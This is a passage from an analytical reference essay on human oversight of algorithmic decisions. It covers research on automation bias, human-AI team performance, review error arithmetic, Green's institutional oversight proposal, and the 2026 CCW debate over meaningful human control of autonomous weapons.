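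Huq also distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. Suppose a model refuses a claimant because people like her often hide income. It would have refused her whether or not she had hidden any, so the refusal gives her no reason to be honest. Huq accepts that statistical evidence is weaker for assigning blame, but he doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision. Much of a welfare agency's work is establishing facts about the past, so his argument applies less easily there than to predictions about bail.

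### When is a system good enough to leave alone?

While Huq asks what citizens can claim from the state, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 what happens to the people assigned to watch a machine. Their answer depends on how reliable the system is compared with people in the same domain. For high-stakes decisions, they generally oppose using a system unless it is significantly better than people.

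They argue that a mostly reliable system makes its overseers complacent. If the system fails constantly, overseers stay alert, and if it almost never fails, their inattention does little harm. The danger lies in between, where errors are rare enough for people to stop checking but common enough to hurt someone. Human oversight may provide little protection in this range, yet Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that it has become a centrepiece of efforts to regulate government algorithms.

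Zerilli and colleagues prefer to divide a decision into parts, with a highly reliable system handling some alone and people doing the others themselves, so that nobody has to monitor a machine that is usually right. They cautiously make an exception for systems so plainly imperfect that people will keep using their own judgement.

Their main example is New Zealand's public accident insurer, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96% of them. In 2018 the insurer planned to use software that could accept straightforward claims but not decline any. Claims that were incomplete, hard to classify or too complex would go to staff. Only a person could therefore refuse a claim, and staff would not have to check thousands of obvious acceptances.

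A difficulty is that their position treats "better than human" and "almost perfect" as nearly the same standard. The housing benefit model is better than human, with an error rate of 5% against 8% for humans, but it still gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong. A complacent overseer would miss most of these errors. Removing her would save her salary but would not correct the errors, so the agency would still need another safeguard, such as review on request.

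A system that outperforms people can also stop doing so. Shneiderman recalls Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks well at first. Its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms and in people's behaviour, and Google withdrew the website after two years. If the extent of human control depends on a system's performance, someone has to keep measuring that performance after people stop making the decisions.

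### Can high automation and high human control go together?

So far, more automation has meant a weaker human role. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, rejects this trade-off. He traces it to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the bottom, people do everything, and at the top, the computer decides everything and ignores them. At levels in between, the computer may act only with people's approval, or give them a limited time to veto its choice. The five human roles in this reference follow a similar scale.

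Shneiderman replaces the line with two separate dimensions, automation and human control. A bicycle has little automation and its rider is in control, while an airbag is highly automated and deploys too fast for anyone to control. For most complex tasks, he recommends a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user frames the picture and can tap the screen to change the focus.

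Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation. For example, he approves of devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car or a pilot from engaging reverse thrust in flight.

His most detailed example is a pump that gives pain relief to hospital patients. In the version he recommends, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose and prevent an overdose. The designers decide how the pump calculates the dose and what limits it follows, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. Nobody approves each dose, so human control is high only if it includes the patient's requests, the designers' decisions and the staff's monitoring.

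The same is true of his other examples. A lift passenger chooses the floor, but engineers have already decided how the lift will get there and when the doors may open. This works well because the passenger is both the user and the person affected, wants something simple and notices at once if the lift goes to the wrong floor. A housing benefit model is different because the agency uses it but the claimant lives with the result, so officials could have excellent controls over its settings while the claimant had none.

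Shneiderman's framework removes the conflict between automation and human control when software only prepares a decision. The software could collect payslips, add up earnings and find the relevant rules, but the caseworker would still decide, so both automation and her control over the case would be high. Once software also chooses the outcome and puts it into effect, people no longer decide the case first. Their control shifts to designing and supervising the system, where they can set its limits, monitor it or reverse its decisions later.

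That may be a good exchange, particularly if the claimant gets some of the control, such as the chance to correct her recorded income before the model decides. But an agency could also call its system high in human control because a manager can adjust a threshold. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Until those measures exist, anyone who claims that a system is high in both should specify who controls what, and whether they can act before the decision takes effect.

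## Do human overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Green concluded in a 2022 article that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption, built into laws that require human oversight, that a person who sees a wrong output will usually notice and correct it. Later research is slightly more favourable to overseers. People who work with AI usually do better than people who work alone, but they often do worse than the AI alone.

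### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. One kind gives criminal courts a score for each defendant, and the other helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania screen reports of child neglect and abuse. He sorted the documents by what they mainly ask for:

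- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm.
- Seven require the human part in a decision to be "meaningful".

These proportions describe only Green's sample, not laws worldwide, because he found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles. All ten documents about the American risk tools are among the fourteen that stress discretion. Several come from organisations that built or run the tools and so have an obvious interest in pointing out that officials can always overrule a tool.

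Green first claims that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require of them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. It is hard to establish how many of those detentions were mistakes, because no one can observe what the detained people would have done if released. The judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation from Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

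Green's second claim is that oversight requirements protect bad systems and the people who chose them. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the software's suppliers put an unreliable tool into use and are therefore more responsible than the officers. The rule that officers must check each match made it much easier to present the arrest as their failure.

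The second claim depends partly on the first. If overseers reliably caught errors, requiring human oversight would be a good reason to feel safer about a flawed system.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

Green drew on individual studies, so he may have given too little weight to the favourable ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a caseworker does when deciding or approving a claim.

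The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

That average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to work alone. One experiment found both effects with the same design and the same interface:

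| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results in the table. The explanation is awkward for oversight policies because institutions often adopt a system expecting it to outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to check it.

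Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for generative systems only. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35.

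The newer analysis warrants some caution. It is a preprint, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different sets of studies, which makes it more convincing.

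### Doctors who see an AI's answer

Human overseers can also reject AI advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Policy writers worry mostly about the opposite mistake, automation bias, but rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

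Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes in medicine. They built an assistant that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

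When a physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But citations are supposed to help people check an answer, and here physicians who thought they had found support for a wrong answer mostly adopted it.

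The published counts also show that the assistant's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians were much more accurate with the assistant than without it, but would have been more accurate still if they had copied its answer every time.

Trials with other systems have had broadly similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial, although GPT-4 did well by itself. GPT-4 is now an old model, and reviews from 2026 find that clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

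A trial in lung pathology had a better result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 observations. The same paper introduces the model, so a replication by an outside team would be useful. Pathologists can also look at the tissue themselves, an advantage that many overseers lack.

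### Recruiters and bank staff

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision can look reasonable even when the pattern is unfair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

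The applicants were real people. Earlier that year they had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well or repaid a lot. Each professional saw 12 pairs, under one of three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
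- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both, and which favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

The researchers told the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the others followed the fair AI. The professionals favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

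None of the professionals followed the AI automatically. Even when it rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Such aversion is compatible with the shift against women, because advice that changes a few choices in every hundred, always in the same direction, still changes who gets hired. Frequent disagreement with a system, which Wagner treats as a sign of real human involvement, therefore does not show that the overseer is protecting anyone.

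Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that the professionals relied on the AI selectively, overriding the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicants they already preferred and following the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. Their figures support a more modest claim, that the advice neither removed nor strengthened the professionals' biases. A professional's stated preferences affected the choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

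Participants in an American experiment agreed much more closely with biased advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the University of Washington study, in which people chose three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Without advice they picked candidates from different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026), but with biased advice they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

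The results of the two hiring experiments may differ so much because of the candidates. In the American experiment, the qualified candidates were equally good on paper, so participants had little reason to resist a recommendation. The European professionals could weigh income, education and interview scores against the recommendation. Real shortlists often contain several candidates who are hard to separate, and a biased system could have the most influence in those cases.

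### When review makes decisions worse

An overseer can miss the system's errors and can also spoil its right decisions. A formula combines the two. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the overseer puts right, and f the share of the system's right decisions that she wrongly changes. After her review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

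e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Suppose the housing benefit model gets 5% of claims wrong and the caseworker catches 30% of its errors. These inputs are illustrative. For every 1,000 claims, the result depends on how often she changes a right decision:

| Wrong-override rate (f) | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Final error rate |
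|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| 1% | 35 | 9.5 | 4.45% |
| About 1.6% | 35 | 15 | 5% |
| 3% | 35 | 28.5 | 6.35% |

If f, the share of right decisions that the caseworker changes to wrong ones, is 3%, her review makes the agency's decisions less accurate. Her review helps only if f is below about 1.6%, or fewer than 15 of the 950 right decisions. When there are two possible outcomes, such as "pay" and "refuse", it helps only if more than half of her changes are improvements. An agency could check this with a blind audit of the changed claims.

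The more accurate the system, the fewer mistakes an overseer can make before her review does more harm than good. If the model were wrong in 1% of claims and she caught 30% of its errors, review would help only if she wrongly changed less than 0.3% of its right decisions. If the model were wrong in 20% of claims and she caught the same share of errors, that limit would be 7.5%. The same arithmetic applies to someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time.

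The dermatology study suggests what real values might look like. If the physicians' final answers count as a review of the assistant's, e was 12.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer on 31 of the assistant's 92 errors, so h was about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 questions the assistant had got right, so f was about 10%, more than twice the break-even rate. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and either kept it or moved to another wrong one.

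The physicians were answering exam-style questions and had not been told to supervise anything, so the comparison with oversight is loose. Still, on 44 questions both the physician and the assistant started with a wrong answer, and the physicians corrected none of them. All 31 errors they avoided were on questions they had answered correctly before they saw the advice. An overseer is unlikely to catch an error in a case she would have got wrong herself.

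Overseers may also miss the errors that matter most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The overall share of errors caught would not show this, because a slightly wrong payment and a very wrong one count equally towards it.

### Harms that an error rate leaves out

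The formula also gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. Suppose the agency sends the caseworker only the model's refusals, so that she can overturn refusals but cannot create new wrongful ones. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and she works at the rates in the last row of the table, she corrects 15 of them and wrongly pays about 28 other claimants. Total errors rise, but a government might well accept two mistaken payments to stop one eligible family from losing its housing support.

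Accuracy studies cannot settle the dignity argument. A caseworker who reads a claimant's whole file and agrees with a correct refusal does not change the outcome, so she adds nothing to h. But according to the dignity argument, she has still given the claimant the consideration owed to them.

An error rate can show when it would be unfair to blame the overseer for a mistake, but not who should be held responsible. If trained caseworkers given the same files and time miss 70% of planted errors, an overseer who missed a particular error did nothing unusual, and the managers who set up the review have more to explain.

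Green adds that some uses would be wrong even if overseers caught every error. His example is facial recognition, where greater accuracy could make surveillance more effective. Reliable oversight would then make it harder to argue that the police should not have the system at all.

### What helps overseers catch more

The best-supported condition for effective oversight is that the overseer has information the system lacks, or is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better than either people or AI alone in these cases. This may also help explain the result from Allegheny County, where staff screen the calls themselves and presumably had more to go on than a score. The Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked this condition by design, because the professionals were given the same facts about each applicant as the AI. In interviews afterwards,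 participants said they added value by judging a candidate's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them little chance to do.

Dividing the work may be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance. The finding does, however, agree with Zerilli and colleagues' advice not to make anyone monitor a machine that is usually right.

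Training helps overseers catch errors, although probably less than policies assume. Green reports that it reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they volunteered for the study, so the training may not explain the difference.

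Overseers also need time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an online experiment in which trained pathology experts relied more on AI recommendations under time pressure. Experience and self-assurance seemed to reduce their reliance. An agency that gives its newest staff the largest review quotas would therefore combine two risks, inexperience and time pressure.

Effort affects oversight even without a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many review screens require one click to confirm a suggestion but a form to override it. Some US agencies also require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. It could prevent some bad overrides,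 but it could also discourage good ones. Asking for a short reason for either decision would at least make the effort equal.

Overseers can also record their own answer before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But the dermatologists also answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong. Recording both answers also lets the agency see later which way the advice moved people.

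The 2024 analysis found that AI explanations had no effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people improved more when the AI gave explanations. Both results make sense if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI. That raises accuracy when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help an overseer catch the AI's errors.

Overseers rarely find out whether they were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

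The agency can produce such data by seeding test errors. It mixes claims with known answers into the caseworker's queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. The wrong ones give an estimate of h and the right ones an estimate of f. The agency cannot estimate either from its live claims because it does not know which of those are wrong. Airports use a similar method when they project images of fictional weapons into baggage scans. The practical case for seeding is strong, but measuring a catch rate does not by itself raise it. Seeded errors need to resemble real ones, or caseworkers will learn to recognise the tests. If the agency seeds only errors, it will reward staff for overruling everything.

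An overseer who spots an error must still be willing to act on it. The evidence for this comes less from experiments than from real cases, such as the pressure on staff in Poland's job centres and in the Robodebt scheme. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study faced no such pressure during the experiment, but they said in interviews that they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Protecting staff from punishment for overruling the system may therefore not be enough if they believe the organisation wants them to agree with it. An agency could make its position clearer by reviewing confirmations as closely as overrides, so that caseworkers must justify approving a wrong decision as fully as changing a right one.

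### Making the agency prove that oversight works

Green wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before they adopt it, an approach he calls institutional oversight. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms run without human oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by testing and transparency. People should decide without the algorithm if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. A trustworthy algorithm can decide with little or no human involvement when the decision needs little discretion. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research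 shows a benefit.

If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency must also show that they can do the job. Green proposes testing this first in experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap to run, and then with the officials who would use the system. After adopting the system, the agency keeps monitoring its use, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

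In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency must publish its proposal, accept comments and explain how it responded to them.

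The proposal requires justification for the algorithm but not for the existing human process. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of claims, they can continue without anyone writing a report to justify it, while a better system may wait years for approval. Green accepts that the status quo is not the only alternative to an algorithm, but his default still favours people in most of the mixed cases. It would be fairer to test the current process and the algorithm on the same sample of claims.

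Public approval also may not reliably protect people with little political influence. A council might approve a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud because most voters will never claim the benefit. A small agency may be unable to afford proper experiments, although it could share them with other agencies that use the same software.

The demand for evidence is the most useful part, and it does not depend on the rest. Before the housing benefit model went live, the agency could run it on old claims that a panel had decided carefully, and have caseworkers review its answers under their normal workload. This would take a few weeks and give estimates of e, h and f. If f were 3%, the agency would know that its planned safeguard increased the number of errors, and could redesign the review or limit it to refusals before any claimant depended on it.

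## How much human control should the use of force require?

Weapons have caused one of the longest international arguments about the human role in automation. UNESCO asks for a final human decision in matters of life and death because nobody can undo a death, whereas an agency that wrongly refuses a benefit can usually pay it later. That demand is hard to meet in war, where a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile and an enemy may jam the radio link that a distant operator needs.

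The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence, so states have mostly debated weapons elsewhere. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that prohibits or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Lethal autonomous weapons systems can identify, select and attack a target without a person's intervention. Whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. A remotely operated drone does not count as one if its operator makes the targeting decisions, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

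### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI*. A year later, the concept was a central theme of the CCW talks. The word "meaningful" excludes control in name only, such as that of an operator who fires whenever a light turns green without deciding anything herself.

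Article 36 wanted this control over "individual attacks". In the military sense, one attack can include many strikes, so this would not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander could order a single half-hour attack on an airfield and leave a swarm of drones to pick out forty parked aircraft as targets.

The term probably caught on partly because it left such questions open. *Human-controllable AI* reports that the term still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. The United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

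Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more exact account in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A thief who would have walked away on seeing a guard responds to reasons, but someone whose compulsion is so strong that he steals in front of the guard does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to processes that run partly through a machine.

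### Tracking and tracing

Their account sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

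Tracking and tracing can both be satisfied even when nobody approves individual shots. Suppose a navy protects a harbour with an automatic anti-missile gun. The commander closes the airspace, switches the gun on for two hours, and sets it to fire only at objects heading for the harbour faster than any airliner can fly. If a light aircraft strayed in, the gun would not fire, so its behaviour tracks her reasons for sparing civilians. She has trained on the gun, knows how it fails and accepts that she must answer for what it hits, so tracing is also satisfied.

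Approving each strike, however, may satisfy neither condition. A drone operator might have ten seconds to confirm a target that the software has labelled "combatant". If the software detects rifles but not raised hands, it will give a surrendering soldier the same label. Tracking then fails unless the operator happens to notice the hands. If neither she nor anyone else in the chain knows about this weakness, tracing fails too, and she is no easier to blame than Sparrow's fighter pilot, who trusted a computer's label.

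The account needs a further moral or legal theory to decide whose reasons are "relevant", because the people involved may have conflicting ones. A commander may want a quick victory, for example, while the law requires him to wait until a street is clear. Tracking is also hard to verify, because no trial can reproduce everything on a battlefield and an enemy will try to deceive the system. Tracing may be too easy to satisfy, since one well-informed person is enough, even if the soldiers who use the weapon know little about it.

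The account still matters for the policy debate because a government could adopt the two conditions as its definition of control and let a weapon choose its own targets. It could do so while accepting the argument by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, that people can bear meaningful responsibility only if they have meaningful control over weapons.

### A decision on each attack, the Red Cross limits and the US formula

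The strictest position is that a person must make every decision to attack. *Human-controllable AI* takes this position in its advice on high-risk operations, including the deployment of autonomous weapons, where AI must be "solely" a support tool and humans must make the final decision. This position is the easiest to state, and it satisfies those who think that a machine's choice to kill violates human dignity. It would also forbid the harbour gun, unless switching the gun on counts as the decision. It would not guarantee better decisions, since the crew of the USS Vincennes had full control and still shot down a civilian airliner.

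The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and limit, and those that target people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban the development and use of systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The proposed ban also covers weapons whose target profile, the pattern that the sensors look for, represents a person.

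The ICRC would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only while they use it, and a weapon whose target profile matches the bus might hit it later, when it is full of commuters. The proposal restricts what can trigger the weapon, so autonomous weapons could still kill people, such as a tank's crew.

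The US formula comes from Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons as a class, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before the armed forces use them. American diplomats have told the CCW talks that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and the circumstances.

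"Judgment" also differs from "control". A commander who studies the terrain and then launches a drone she cannot recall has exercised judgement but has no control after launch. An operator with an abort button but no picture of the target has control and very little basis for judgement.

The positions come apart when commanders send drones to search an area for an hour without a radio link:

| Position | Drones that search for tanks | Drones that search for soldiers |
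|---|---|---|
| A person decides on each attack | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed if the effects are predictable and the area, duration and targets are limited | Forbidden |
| US directive | Allowed if human judgement is "appropriate" and the weapon passes any required review | The same test |

The ICRC's standard is the easiest for outsiders to check, because an inspector could in principle examine a weapon's target profile, whereas the US armed forces mostly decide for themselves whether a commander's judgement was appropriate.

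### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The CCW states asked the Group of Governmental Experts to find wording that all of them could accept for the elements of an "instrument", which could be anything from a declaration to a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise both. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described them this way to a preparatory meeting for the CCW's next review conference, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

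The drafts show what such specifications look like. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of December 2025, asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, found these in the draft then before the group:

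- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with the law and ethical considerations;
- limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks;
- an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

None of these measures requires a person to approve a strike. Under them, people set the terms beforehand and can sometimes intervene, which are the fifth and third roles on this reference's scale. Even the power to intervene was optional in the December draft, under which states were to make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it had a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that nobody could recall but that destroyed itself after an hour would have met that standard.

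Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (2025) records the chair asking whether people could exercise context-appropriate control indirectly, before the system selected a target. A United Nations transcript shows that, on the last evening, Türkiye's delegate answered that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also maintained that the rule on mission parameters allows a weapon to act on its own within parameters that a human has already authorised.

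Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase that the chair and Türkiye used, "human" modifies only "judgment". A government could therefore argue that software limits count as the control, as long as a person exercised judgment at some point. The September draft's requirement for a responsible chain of command weighs against that reading, but the phrase is more open to dispute than the 2025 wording.

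The definition determines which weapons the elements cover. The chair stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode should therefore count even if its operators normally approve each strike. He also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks, from a particular formation that personnel have identified. A weapon that selects targets within a category falls under the definition, but one that soldiers send against a formation they have identified apparently may not.

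Reaching agreement required removing provisions from earlier drafts. The December draft contained a rule against manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session of 3 September, the chair explains that he removed the rule because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The limit to military objectives by nature had disappeared by July, and the July draft did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC nevertheless called that draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. After the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the result fell well below its expectations.

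### Why the Review Conference did not start treaty negotiations

The group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference, a meeting that the CCW states hold every five years. The conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW.

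Many states had wanted more. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These figures measure different things, and a state could back "an instrument" without supporting a binding one. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block what the others want. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), an article on a Greek news site, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules.

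The main argument against such rules is that existing law is enough. An army that uses an autonomous weapon must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance, but said the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide".

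Austria replied that many different national approaches and interpretations would undermine the law. This answers Russia's last point well, because if each state decides what counts as human control, hardly any state can fail to exercise it. The CCW's history also counts against the claim that general rules make specific ones unnecessary. States agreed on a separate protocol against blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

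The ICRC argues that the general rules give too little protection when autonomous weapons target people. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could do so without a significant risk of violations. Soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but a sensor that recognises a human shape may miss the change. The weapons could also spread to police forces, which may generally use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. A rule that only requires compliance with the law does little to prevent this spread, because the danger comes from who acquires the weapons.

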